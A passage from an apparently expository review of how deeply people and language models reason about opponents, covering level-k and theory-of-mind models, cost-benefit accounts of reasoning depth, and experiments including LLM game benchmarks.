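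In the coordination game, selection led to a mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents. The 1-ToM agents do well while they are rare, because most of their partners are deeper, but once they are common they often meet each other and fail to coordinate. When Devaine and colleagues mixed the two games, low-order agents made up most of the population once the share of cooperative encounters passed a threshold. This threshold was lower the longer the agents played together. 0-ToM agents survived only in one-shot games.

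Devaine and colleagues conclude that the limits of human theory of mind can be explained without any biological disadvantage to deeper reasoning, such as needing a larger brain. Their results support this only for populations that cooperate often enough. When all encounters are competitive, the informational disadvantage reduces the deepest type's winnings but doesn't stop it from taking over, so something else would have to limit depth in those populations.

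Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, see an apparent contradiction between these competitive results and Stahl's (1993) earlier finding that being right is as good as being smart. Stahl's smarter players ended up no fitter, even though they knew exactly how many players there were at each lower level. Both findings can hold because a fixed action stays right only while the situation stays the same, and in repeated hide-and-seek the right box keeps changing as the opponent learns.

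Shallow players can also survive when there is no single right action. *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) studies populations of fixed level-k types and finds that, under plausible conditions, lower types coexist with higher ones. It extends this result to a learning model in which the anchor is the average of past play.

The 11–20 game illustrates how this can happen. Suppose level-k players meet at random, and the population has the following shares at each level.

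| Level | Request | Share of players | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 19 | 10% | 19 + 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15% | 18 + 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 20% | 17 + 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 16 + 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 25% | 15 + 5 |
| 6 | 14 | none | 14 + 5 |

Everyone earns 20 shekels on average, including the players who don't think about their opponents at all. A level-6 newcomer would earn only 19, so thinking more deeply than everyone else doesn't pay here. Each type depends on the one just below it for its bonus, so a level that became too common would earn less than the level above it. The shares might cycle rather than settle at these values.

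In some games, depth of reasoning makes no difference to where a population ends up. Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, model players who repeatedly revise their actions. A level-1 player expects the others to repeat their current actions, a level-2 player expects them to respond to the current actions, and so on. Players occasionally make mistakes, though mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

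Their result concerns games with a *risk-dominant* outcome, roughly one whose actions are safer when a player can't be sure what the others will do. In the stag hunt described earlier, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, while a stag is worth 4 or nothing, depending on the other hunter. The two cases add up to 6 for the hare and 4 for the stag, so hunting hares is risk-dominant. If mistakes are rare enough, the population will spend nearly all its time hunting hares, whether the hunters are shallow, deep or a mixture. Depth can still change behaviour a great deal in the short run.

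Nax and Newton also mention a model by Yuval Heller in which foresight is a disadvantage. Two players who know far in advance when a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas will end can't cooperate for long. Players who find out later can cooperate until they do, and selection may favour them.

### Limits that arise when thinking is free

Two recent models of this kind of foresight use the Centipede Game. Two players take turns either passing, which doubles the pot, or ending the game by taking 80% of the pot and leaving 20% for the other. The pot starts at 0.50, so in the four-step version the taker gets 0.40 at the first step, 0.80 at the second, 1.60 at the third and 3.20 at the fourth. Someone who reasons back from the last step concludes that taking at once is best. In most experiments, however, people stop between a third and two thirds of the way through.

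Lenaerts and colleagues simulated 500 players, each with a fixed belief about when others would take and a fixed depth of reasoning from 0 to 4. Each step of reasoning can move the planned take one step earlier, but an error can put it one step too early or too late. Deeper reasoning carried no penalty. With the error rate and selection pressure that best matched the experiments, depth 2 was the most common, and depths above 3 were the rarest. In a six-step game that allowed depths up to 6, players above depth 3 almost or completely disappeared.

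This looks like overshoot again. If the opponent will take at the fourth step, the first player does best by taking at the third, and gets 1.60. A first player who reasons further and takes at the first step gets 0.40. These players can't fall back on a lower level because they never revise their beliefs.

The deeper players who survived tended to be optimists. One successful type believed that others would pass all the way to the end, but reasoned three steps back from there and so took the pot about halfway through the game. Its unrealistic starting belief offset the effect of its deeper reasoning. When the pot didn't grow, players had less to gain by waiting, and the most successful ones took early and did little or no reasoning.

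In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) included players who erred in either direction, players who tended to take too late, and players who tended to take too early. Deeper reasoning carried no penalty here either, yet players at levels 4 and 5 disappeared as selection became stronger, because each step of reasoning inherits the errors of the step before and adds its own. If each step goes wrong 19% of the time, five steps in a row all go right only about 35% of the time. With an error rate of 6%, they all go right about 73% of the time.

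Saponara and colleagues got these two error rates by fitting their model to two sets of experimental data. At 6%, strong selection left mostly players at levels 1 to 3, with level 2 the most common. At 19%, strong selection favoured level-1 players who tended to take too late. When the population included only these late-taking players, unbiased level-1 players and non-reasoners, it could settle at about 60% late-taking level-1 players and 40% non-reasoners.

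Unlike the informational cost, these reasoning errors don't depend on how much there is to learn about the opponent. A player who knew the opponent's starting belief exactly could still make mistakes in working out a reply. Lenaerts and colleagues accounted for the effort of reasoning separately, by adding a penalty. When the penalty rose by the same amount with each level, it changed the overall pattern of beliefs only when they made it excessive.

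## When is another level of reasoning worth its cost?

The best request in the 11–20 game was 18 shekels against the crowd of mixed levels described earlier. That calculation left out the time and effort of thinking. Someone who is tired, or has ten seconds to decide, may do better to stop reasoning sooner and make a slightly worse request.

A *resource-rational* player thinks only as far as the expected gain exceeds the cost of thinking. Let U(k) be the expected payoff from playing at level k, and let c(k) be what it costs, in time and effort, to get from level k−1 to level k. The player takes the k-th step only if

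U(k) − U(k−1) > c(k).

This cost is separate from the informational cost of sophistication, which is a loss of accuracy rather than effort.

Requests at levels 0 to 3 earned 20.0, 23.0, 24.6 and 22.0 shekels against that crowd. The first step adds 3.0 shekels and the second adds 1.6, but acting on the third loses 2.6. If the effort of each step is as bad for the player as losing 1 shekel, the player stops at level 2. At a cost of 2 shekels a step, the player stops at level 1, and at 4 it isn't worth thinking about the opponent at all. A player who works out level 3 can still ask for 18, but gains nothing from the extra step.

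As long as the opponents stay the same, higher stakes push a resource-rational player towards the best level and never past it. If shekels were worth ten times as much and thinking were no harder, the second step would be worth 16 of the old shekels and almost anyone would take it, but the third step would still be a mistake.

### Judging a thought before having it

A player can't know that the second step is worth 1.6 shekels without already having taken it, because the player must know that level 2 means asking for 18 and have some idea of how many people ask for 19. Estimating the gain first doesn't avoid the problem, because the estimate also takes thought, and one can ask whether it is worth making.

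Alaoui and Penta (2013), in *Strategic Thinking and Value of Reasoning*, accept that the value a person puts on the next step need not match what the step turns out to teach. They tie that value to the payoffs of the game, which a player can see before thinking any further. In one version that Alaoui and Penta use, the value of the k-th step is

v(k) = the maximum of u(s, t) − u(a(k−1), t),

taken over every action t that the opponent might choose and every reply s. It is the most that the player could possibly gain by abandoning the current choice.

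In their version of the 11–20 game, the bonus is 20 tokens and a tie earns each player an extra 10. A player inclined to ask for 19 has most to regret if the opponent asks for 18, because asking for 17 would then have earned 37 tokens instead of 19. The next step of reasoning is therefore worth 18 tokens, or 78 if the bonus is 80.

The formula doesn't require the player to guess how many people will ask for each amount, but the value it gives has little to do with what the step will actually earn. For a player already at level 2, it values the third step at 21 tokens, however few levels the opponents reason. Someone who follows it continues until thinking becomes too hard, even if further steps would earn nothing more, and so may work through more levels than they can use.

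### A depth that depends on the stakes

In Alaoui and Penta's 2016 model of endogenous depth, each player has a cost function, c, and a value function, v, which give the cost and the value of each step. The player keeps going until the next step costs more than it is worth:

K(c, v) = the smallest k for which c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1).

This number is the player's capacity in that game. The cost of another level of reasoning depends on the person and on how hard the game is to think about, while its value depends only on the payoffs. The same person therefore has a larger capacity when enough is at stake.

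Alaoui and Penta assume almost nothing about how costs change from step to step. Suppose a player's first four steps cost 2, 5, 9 and 14 tokens. This player's capacity is 2 if every step is worth 6 tokens, and 3 if every step is worth 10. A second player has the same costs for the first three steps but then sees the pattern, so the later steps cost almost nothing. Raising the value from 6 to 10 takes this player from level 2 to the end of the chain. A third player may be unable to get past level 2, however much each step is worth.

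Players in the model look only one step ahead. When each step is worth 6 tokens, the second player stops before the hard third step and never learns that the later steps are easy. Alaoui and Penta consider this realistic because people can't evaluate thoughts they haven't had.

Capacity alone doesn't settle the move. The player also has some idea of how hard the opponent finds the game and how much the opponent stands to gain, and these give the opponent's presumed capacity. In the simplest case,

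played level = min(own capacity, opponent's presumed capacity + 1).

A player with a capacity of 4 who expects an opponent with a capacity of 1 plays at level 2. If the same player expects an opponent with a capacity of 6, they play at level 4, their maximum. The standard level-k model cannot represent this second case, because its players always believe that their opponent reasons less deeply than they do.

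The formula also implies that changing the stakes may not change behaviour. If the player's own capacity is the lower number, offering the player more money can raise the level they play, but offering the opponent more can't. If the opponent's presumed capacity sets the limit, only the opponent's stakes matter.

The right level also depends on the capacity the opponent thinks the player has. Suppose the player has a capacity of 5 and the opponent has a capacity of 3. If the opponent thinks the player's capacity is 1, the opponent will play at level 2, and the player should answer at level 3. If the opponent thinks it is higher, the opponent will play at level 3, and the player should answer at level 4. So a deceiver whom the observer underestimates may need one level fewer.

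In the model, a player with a capacity of 5 who faces an opponent with a capacity of 1 works through all five levels and then plays at level 2, which wastes the effort spent on the other three. A player trying to save effort would stop sooner. Alaoui and Penta mention an alternative in which the player stops on reaching the opponent's limit. They say it fits the same framework once some terms are reinterpreted, so choices alone probably wouldn't reveal whether people stop there or reason up to their own capacity.

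### Changing the stakes and the opponent

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona, using their version of the 11–20 game. Each token was worth 5 euro cents. The reward for a tie makes 11 the best reply to 11, so the chain of best replies ends there instead of jumping back to 20. A lower request therefore always means more steps of reasoning.

Alaoui and Penta divided students by subject in half the sessions, with mathematics and sciences on one side and humanities on the other, and by their score on a test of logical puzzles in the other half. They expected everyone to regard the science students and the high scorers as the stronger reasoners. Each student played against someone from the same group, then against someone from the other group. In a third version, the student played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen while facing another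 member of that group. This version tests whether students consider whom their opponent is thinking about. Students played all three versions with a bonus of 20 tokens and again with a bonus of 80, and nobody learned any results until the end.

The average requests were as follows:

| Group and bonus | Against own group | Against other group | Against other group playing among itself |
|---|---|---|---|
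| Stronger, 20 tokens | 17.3 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Stronger, 80 tokens | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Weaker, 20 tokens | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Weaker, 80 tokens | 16.2 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

Quadrupling the bonus lowered the average request in every column, by half a token to slightly more than one token. The most common requests generally moved from levels 1 and 2 to levels 2 and 3. About 80% of the students who changed their request did so in the direction the model predicts.

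Changing the opponent had a smaller effect. With the small bonus, students in the stronger group asked for about 0.4 tokens more against the weaker group than against their own, and about 0.6 more when the weaker student had been facing another weaker student. Only the larger difference has strong statistical support. The weaker group's requests did not clearly differ between opponents, as one would expect of people already reasoning as deeply as they can. With the large bonus, the stronger group's requests largely stopped differing too. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected everybody to think hard for an 80-token bonus, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

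The supposedly weaker group's average request was lower than the stronger group's throughout, which in this game counts as deeper play. But a lower average can also mean more guessing, because entirely random requests would average 15.5.

Alaoui and Penta also calculated what each request would have earned against the students' actual choices. For the stronger group playing among itself, the averages were:

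| Request | Level | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| 19 | 1 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| 18 | 2 | 25.0 | 27.3 |
| 17 | 3 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 20.3 | 37.9 |

With the small bonus, the first two steps raise earnings and the third doesn't, as in the invented crowd. The large bonus made the opponents play lower numbers, which lowered the best request to 17. With that bonus, level 2 earns no more than level 1, so a player who valued each step correctly but looked only one step ahead would stop at level 1 and miss the additional 12 tokens from requesting 17. The equilibrium request of 11 earned less than any other in every treatment with the small bonus.

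### Other games and other formal accounts

The Barcelona experiment tested only predictions that hold whatever the exact cost and value functions are. To test more specific predictions, Alaoui and Penta used experiments by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who had changed the payoffs of several well-known games. In a Traveler's Dilemma with requests from 180 to 300, roughly 80% of players asked for close to the maximum when the penalty for asking for more than the other player was 5. When the penalty was 180, roughly 80% asked for close to the minimum. This shift fits the model, because a larger penalty makes thinking more valuable. It also fits ordinary level-1 play, because a player who expects random requests does best by asking for 290 when the penalty is 5 and 180 when the penalty is 180.

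In another, more informative game, Goeree and Holt added 300 to every payoff. This left the differences between payoffs unchanged, so nobody had a reason to think harder. Players in one role hardly changed their behaviour, but in the other role the share choosing the more popular action rose from 68% to 84%, which the model doesn't explain.

Alaoui and Penta also fitted one number, the share of less capable players, to a single treatment and used it to predict others. In a coordination game, they predicted that both players would choose the more rewarding option 34% of the time, and Goeree and Holt had observed 32%. But they also used the data to narrow down how many levels separated the two types of player, so the model had more freedom to fit than one free number would give it.

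In their 2013 paper, Alaoui and Penta describe reasoning as a machine that moves from one mental state to the next. Each state includes the action that the person currently thinks best, along with preferences about which game to play and whether to think more before playing it. They list some conditions on these preferences, for example that thinking has value only because it may improve the choice of action. They then prove that anyone who meets the conditions acts *as if* comparing a cost with a value when deciding whether to stop thinking, though they don't claim that people do this calculation in their heads.

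This removes the need to estimate the value of a thought before having it, since the person's depth is where the reasoning ends. But nobody can observe the cost function directly, and some cost function will fit almost any stopping point, so the theory makes testable predictions only when one compares games. Alaoui and Penta assume that two games with the same chain of best replies are equally hard to think about, so any difference in depth must come from the payoffs. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) extends the account to problems without an opponent, such as research and development. It also discusses behaviour that doesn't seem to fit a comparison of costs and benefits, such as choking under pressure.

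A proposal from cognitive science and AI applies a similar rule to working out what someone else believes. In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026), a person builds small models of what somebody else has seen and heard, and checks them against that individual's behaviour. Let C be the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the models account for the behaviour. The gain from the k-th level is

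ΔC(k) = expected C with k levels − expected C with k−1 levels,

and the person stops once this gain falls below a fixed cost, κ. The person also stops on reaching their own capacity or the depth they attribute to the other, whichever is lower.

In Gurney and Marsella's example, a trusted friend tells Sam that a bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. Sam then reads the label, which says "chocolate". To work out what Sam believes, an onlooker has to consider what she heard and whom she trusts. Asking what Sam thinks about the onlooker's thoughts would add almost nothing, so the onlooker stops after one level.

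Someone who follows this rule avoids the waste in Alaoui and Penta's model, because there is no point in attributing five levels of reasoning to a person who uses one. But if they underestimate the other person, they stop reasoning too soon. The rule also measures the gain from another level as confidence rather than money. Since κ is fixed, people have no reason under the rule to think harder when more is at stake, although the students in Barcelona apparently did. One could let κ fall as the stakes rise, but Gurney and Marsella don't specify how. People must also still judge a thought in advance, because ΔC(k) is an expectation about a model they have yet to build. A machine would face the same difficulty, with κ standing for computing time.

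Experiments have tested Alaoui and Penta's model, but Gurney and Marsella's is so far only a proposal. Gurney and Marsella ran a simulation to show that their definitions work together, but they collected no data from participants. With the simulation's default settings, the formula for the number of branches gives zero at the second level, so the nesting ends after one level whatever the value of κ.

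### Is it the cost of thinking or a belief about others?

The Barcelona results don't yet show that thinking takes effort. The larger bonus applied to both players, so students may have asked for less only because they expected their opponents to think harder.

A larger bonus can also change the best request without any further thought. Suppose a player believes that 28% of opponents will ask for 19, 31% for 18 and 30% for 17. With a bonus of 20 tokens, asking for 18 earns 26.7 on average and asking for 17 earns 26.2. With a bonus of 80, asking for 18 earns 43.5 and asking for 17 earns 44.8. The player switches to 17 because the slightly better chance of the larger bonus outweighs the token given up.

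People may play at low levels because they expect others to, as Arad and Rubinstein concluded. An experimenter can't tell from a single choice whether a player's reasoning capacity or beliefs about others set the level, so the experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed.

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2023), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, did this by changing the prize for one player at a time. They recruited about 1,700 people online, and each made a single paid choice among four actions. Each person's points were their percentage chance of winning a prize of either $2.50 or $22, and those who didn't win received $2. Everyone saw the same table of points, so a larger prize didn't make one action more attractive relative to another. Each person's score depended on the choice of someone facing a third person. The researchers could therefore raise one person's prize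 without giving the opponent any reason to act differently.

The chain of reasoning ends at level 2 in the easier of the two games and at level 3 in the harder one.

| Own prize | Opponent's prize | Level 2, easier game | Level 2, harder game | Level 3, harder game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.50 | 32% | 32% | 14% |
| $2.50 | $22 | 37% | 34% | 16% |
| $22 | $2.50 | 50% | 43% | 14% |
| $22 | $22 | 57% | 48% | 15% |

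In the easier game, raising a player's own prize increased level-2 play by 18 or 19 percentage points, while raising the opponent's prize increased it by only 5 to 7. This is roughly consistent with Alaoui and Penta's model, which implies that only their own prize should matter to people who think others find the game about as hard as they do, because such people are at the limit of their own capacity.

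The sums involved also fit the stopping rule. In the easier game, moving from level 1 to level 2 raised the chance of winning against people's actual choices by 9 percentage points when everyone played for $2.50 and by 11 points when everyone played for $22. Since the alternative was $2 in either case, the second step was worth between 4 and 5 cents for the small prize and just over $2 for the large one. On average it was worth half that, because the researchers paid each person either for the choice or for a prediction of the opponent's choice. Perhaps surprisingly, a third of the people playing for the small prize still took the step.

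In the harder game, about 15% chose the level-3 action, whether the prize was large or small. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that complexity limits what incentives can achieve. However, the level-2 action was more likely to win against the actual mix of opponents. The chances of winning with level 2 and level 3 were 46% and 44% when everyone played for the large prize, and 48% and 34% for the small one. A player with unlimited capacity and accurate beliefs would also have chosen level 2, so these results can't show that people were unable to reach level 3.

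People offered a larger prize took over 40% longer to decide, and their predictions about the opponent became more accurate in several respects. They also chose the best reply to their own predictions more often, so some of the rise in level came from fewer careless choices rather than deeper reasoning. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, but Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2021) also use it in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, which builds on Alaoui and Penta's model to link the number of reasoning steps to the time people take.

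Opponents playing for a larger prize were harder to predict. Even if a deceiver has learned how an observer reasons about small sums, the observer may therefore reason differently, and less predictably, about a large one.

An experimenter can also make thinking harder instead of raising its value. Allred, Duffy and Smith (2014), in *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication*, asked people to remember either an easy or a difficult number while they played a series of one-shot games. The difficult number didn't shift their level of reasoning in one consistent direction, although it should have lowered it if effort were all that mattered. One possible reason is that a demanding memory task also changes beliefs, since a struggling player may assume that the opponent is less distracted.

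Zhao (2020), in *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, used memory tasks in a two-person guessing game to vary both the cost of reasoning and what players believed about each other. The changes in level mostly matched Alaoui and Penta's model when players were more capable or faced less capable opponents, but the model explained other cases less well. Zhao concludes that people can reason only a limited number of levels deep, but often use fewer levels than they could because of what they believe about their opponents.

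## How deep do people and language models reason, and do they match their opponent?

A deceiver who wants to stay one level above an observer needs to know roughly how deeply observers usually reason. For people, the best-known figure is the average of 1.5 levels from the cognitive hierarchy model. Camerer and colleagues estimated the average for each of 24 sets of guesses from contests like Nagel's, and the median estimate was 1.61. Across nearly 100 games, averages between 1 and 2 explained the results. At an average of 1.5, about four people in five reason at level 2 or below.

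These figures describe groups, but a deceiver often faces one person. The figures would be the same whether each person kept to their own level or picked a new one for each game.

### Does each person have a level?

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether people keep the same level of reasoning from one game to the next. They had 116 people play ten games without learning any results along the way. Four were "undercutting games", which the players saw as tables of payoffs. The other six were two-player guessing games, in which each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target. Players earn more the closer their guess is to their target times the other player's guess.

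In one guessing game, for example, a player with a target of 0.7 could guess from 100 to 500, and the opponent, with a target of 1.3, could guess from 300 to 900. A level-1 player expects the opponent to guess 600 on average and guesses 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who would guess 390, and guesses 273.

In the undercutting games, 39% of people stayed at one level in all four games, and 63% did so in at least three. Only 6% stayed at one level in all six guessing games. Georganas and colleagues also calculated how often a person's level in one game matched their level in another, counting equilibrium play as a separate level.

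| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| Undercutting games and guessing games | 27% | 29% |

A person's level in one undercutting game helps to predict their level in another, but it doesn't help to predict how they will play a guessing game. Even the ranking of two people reversed from one guessing game to the next almost half the time.

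People's scores on quizzes of strategic and general reasoning mostly did not predict their reasoning level. Some people chose differently when they knew their opponent had the highest quiz score, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would.

Part of this instability may come from how researchers measure levels. Only 14% of the choices in the guessing games exactly matched a level's prediction, so a statistical model had to assign the rest to the most likely level. Georganas and colleagues point out that this kind of model often labels random choices as level 1, which may be one reason so many studies find level 1 to be the most common.

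Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used the same kind of guessing game in an earlier experiment, and 49% of their subjects' choices matched a level exactly. They gave longer instructions and made people pass a test on working out best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompted people to reason in levels. They think level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb that people use, and that only some situations trigger it.

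This is a problem for a deceiver who has watched an observer in one kind of situation and hopes to exploit the same level of reasoning in another.

### Opponents that draw people into deeper reasoning

People can also reason much more deeply than the averages suggest. In *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher-order theory of mind*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge used the Mod game, which is like rock-paper-scissors with more options. Two players each name a number from 1 to 24, and a player scores a point if their number is exactly one above the opponent's. The numbers form a circle, so 1 beats 24.

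Suppose a player named 10 in the last round and the opponent named 15. At order 0, the player expects the opponent to repeat 15, so the player names 16. At order 1, the player thinks the opponent will expect another 10 and name 11, so the player names 12. Higher orders continue in the same way.

| Player's order | Expects the opponent to name | Names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 |
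| 2 | 17 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 | 19 | 20 |

In rock-paper-scissors, with only three moves, several of these orders would have to share a move. Here each has its own.

Participants knowingly played against software agents of orders 1, 2 and 3, in blocks of 20 rounds. Their choices were best explained by order-1 or order-2 reasoning when they faced the order-1 agent, and by order-3 or order-4 reasoning when they faced the order-3 agent. Order 4 is level 5 in the numbering used here, far above the usual estimates. When the agent switched at random between the three orders, simple rules based on past moves explained people's choices better.

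A person can make a fourth-order choice without fourth-order reasoning. In the example above, an order-3 opponent adds four to its own last number, moving from 15 to 19. A person who notices this pattern can name 20 without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Veltman and colleagues included such rules among their candidates, for example always naming a number a fixed distance above the opponent's last one, but the higher orders explained the choices better. However, someone who spotted each new pattern and dropped it when it stopped working might still look like a deep reasoner.

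People are good at spotting patterns only when the patterns are simple. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* analyses rock-paper-scissors games between people and programmed opponents. People readily exploited an opponent that always played rock after paper, but struggled when the opponent's next move depended on more complicated sequences.

### The CHASE model of adaptive depth

A single estimate of depth can't describe someone who plays at order 1 against one opponent and order 4 against another. According to *Brain Activity*, a University of Zurich article about the work of Buergi and colleagues, earlier research on how people read each other relied mostly on short stories or single decisions. Buergi and colleagues instead built CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), a model in which a player's depth can change from round to round.

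In CHASE, a level-0 player acts from habit, tending to repeat the moves they have made most often, with recent moves counting more. A level-1 player expects the opponent to act from habit and plays the move that beats the one they expect. A player at level 2 or above is unsure how deeply the opponent reasons and keeps a probability for each lower level.

Suppose that both players have mostly played rock. The opponent's next move then reveals a lot about their level.

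| Opponent's level | Opponent's reasoning | Opponent's move | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | repeats a habit | rock | paper |
| 1 | expects the player's habit, rock | paper | scissors |
| 2 | expects the player to beat the opponent's habit with paper | scissors | rock |

The player updates these probabilities after each round and replies to the mixture of levels. If the player thinks there is a 20% chance of level 0, a 30% chance of level 1 and a 50% chance of level 2, rock earns 0.2 on average, scissors earns 0.1, and paper loses 0.3. The player will usually choose rock, although the model allows for some random error.

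CHASE has five settings, which researchers estimate from a person's choices: how quickly habits fade, how noisy the person's reasoning is, how strongly the person reacts to evidence about the opponent's level, how much the person dislikes losing, and the greatest depth the person can reach. This last setting, κ, is the person's capacity. The level they actually play depends on the probabilities they assign to the opponent's possible levels. A person with a capacity of 2 considers only opponents at levels 0 and 1, so against a level-2 opponent they keep dividing the probability between two wrong levels.

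### People and GPT-5 at rock-paper-scissors

Sohail and colleagues used CHASE to compare people with language models in two games. Their data cover 251 people and 2,099 language model runs, the latter collected between August and October 2025. In rock-paper-scissors, 184 people played 40 rounds against each of three programs, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. The people believed their opponents were human. The language models were GPT-5 and a version of DeepSeek, and in each run the model played against only one of the programs. The models chose among the letters J, Q and Z because earlier work had shown that language models favour certain moves when the options are called rock, paper and scissors.

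Players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. People's average score fell by 0.03 points per round for each extra level of the opponent's reasoning. DeepSeek's fell by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06.

To see whether players matched their opponent, Sohail and colleagues compared the number of rounds in which CHASE put each player one level above the program with the number at each other level. They excluded the 45% of rounds in which the model gave no level a probability above 50%.

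| | Program at level 0 | Program at level 1 | Program at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | matched | partly matched | not matched |
| DeepSeek | matched | partly matched | not matched |
| GPT-5 | matched | matched | matched |

Against the level-1 program, people played at level 2 more often than at level 3, but no more often than at levels 0 and 1. Against the level-2 program, they didn't favour level 3 over any other level.

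Individuals differed a lot, which the group result doesn't show. By the CHASE estimates, 80 of the 184 people had a capacity of 3, the capacity needed to match the level-2 program. At the end of each block, these 80 gave the right level a higher probability than chance, whichever program they had faced. The other 104 had a lower capacity, or at least showed no sign of a capacity of 3 during the experiment. A level-2 deceiver would therefore have fooled many of the 184 people, but not all.

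GPT-5's advantage is also partly due to the test conditions. Each prompt gave the models a record of the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory. People had three seconds to choose, and the models had no time limit. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison stronger.

Matching the opponent's level had a slight positive correlation with earning more for people and for DeepSeek, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. A model much like the agents of de Weerd and colleagues, which gain and lose confidence in each order, fitted GPT-5's choices better than CHASE did once the comparison accounted for its having fewer parameters.

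### How one extra instruction changes a model's depth

In the study's other game, GPT-5 did no better than people. The player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a level-2 program played the employer and chose whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't.

Sohail and colleagues tested three of the models with two different prompts. One simply asked for a choice. The other asked the model to predict the employer's choice first and then used that prediction to select the reply. The average earnings per round, in cents, were as follows:

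| Model | Choice only | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

People averaged about 27 points on the same scale. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek shirked in 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, a pattern the employer could easily exploit. When GPT-4.1 made a prediction first, a model of level-2 reasoning fitted its choices best.

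The improvement may not all come from deeper reasoning. Gemini's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, yet it still earned much more when it made them. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so making a prediction may have helped partly by breaking a habit.

The same instruction did less for DeepSeek in rock-paper-scissors. Its scores fell less steeply as its opponents reasoned more deeply, but its average score didn't improve, and almost all of its runs stayed at level 1 or below. An extra instruction can change a model's reasoning depth by a level or more in one game and hardly at all in another.

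### Giving every level its own move

Zhang and Sarkar wanted to test models against much deeper opponents than rock-paper-scissors allows, so they looked for games in which every level has its own action. They call this *level-K distinguishability* and define it as

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all levels 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K.

The four-box game fails this condition at level 5, where the hider returns to the third box.

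Language models may also reproduce the usual answers to famous games without reasoning, because their training text probably includes decades of writing about those games. To keep this from spoiling the test, Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers in three known games and added the ring game described earlier.

| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 up |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | Ask for 50 to 70. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and exactly 1 less earns 8. | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
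| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10. Both players pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. A tie earns each player 6. | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Nash demand game | Demand 1 to 20. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the lower demand gets 80% of its amount and the other gets nothing. | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |
| Ring game | Five players earn bonuses for certain differences from their neighbours' numbers. | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 … |

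They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one version of the test, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. The models chose the action exactly one level higher in the following shares of trials:

| Model | 11–20 game | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 54% | 49% | 41% |
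| Qwen 3.6 | 91% | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 | 89% | 88% | 88% | 71% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% | 91% | 87% | 87% |

Three of the models did well, even against deep opponents, although Gemma tended to fall short when the task required nine or ten steps. In most games, a model could have worked out only the first step and then repeated the same subtraction or addition. That approach fails in the ring game because the numbers jump back up after level 3, so good results there are better evidence that the models went through the steps.

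In each game, at least 91% of Sonnet's answers were within one level of the right one. It usually calculated each best response correctly but stopped one step early when the opponent reasoned deeply, so it made the same move as the opponent. In the 11–20 game, for example, a level-5 opponent asks for 60. Matching that request earns 60, while asking for 58 would earn 82.

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that the errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, but the prompt's wording may have contributed. The prompt described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary sentences, while from level 4 on it stated the level number and explained what levels mean. The task became harder just as the wording changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of wording.

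### Working out the level from past moves

In the other version of the test, the models could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves but got no description of the opponent. This is closer to a deceiver's usual situation. Accuracy remained high in the 11–20 game, but it fell to between 10% and 18% in the all-pay auction and below 3% in the Nash demand game.

The models appeared able to count levels but not recognise them, though the past moves contained some noise, and noise can change which action earns the most.

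Suppose the past bids in the auction come from a level-3 bidder. Even with the least noise that Zhang and Sarkar used, only about 63% of the bids are 3, while 23% are 4 and 9% are 5. The test accepts only a bid of 4 as correct, but a bid of 5 earns more on average (5.9 rather than 5.0) because it also beats the 4s. A model that accounts for the spread and bids 5 therefore gets no credit.

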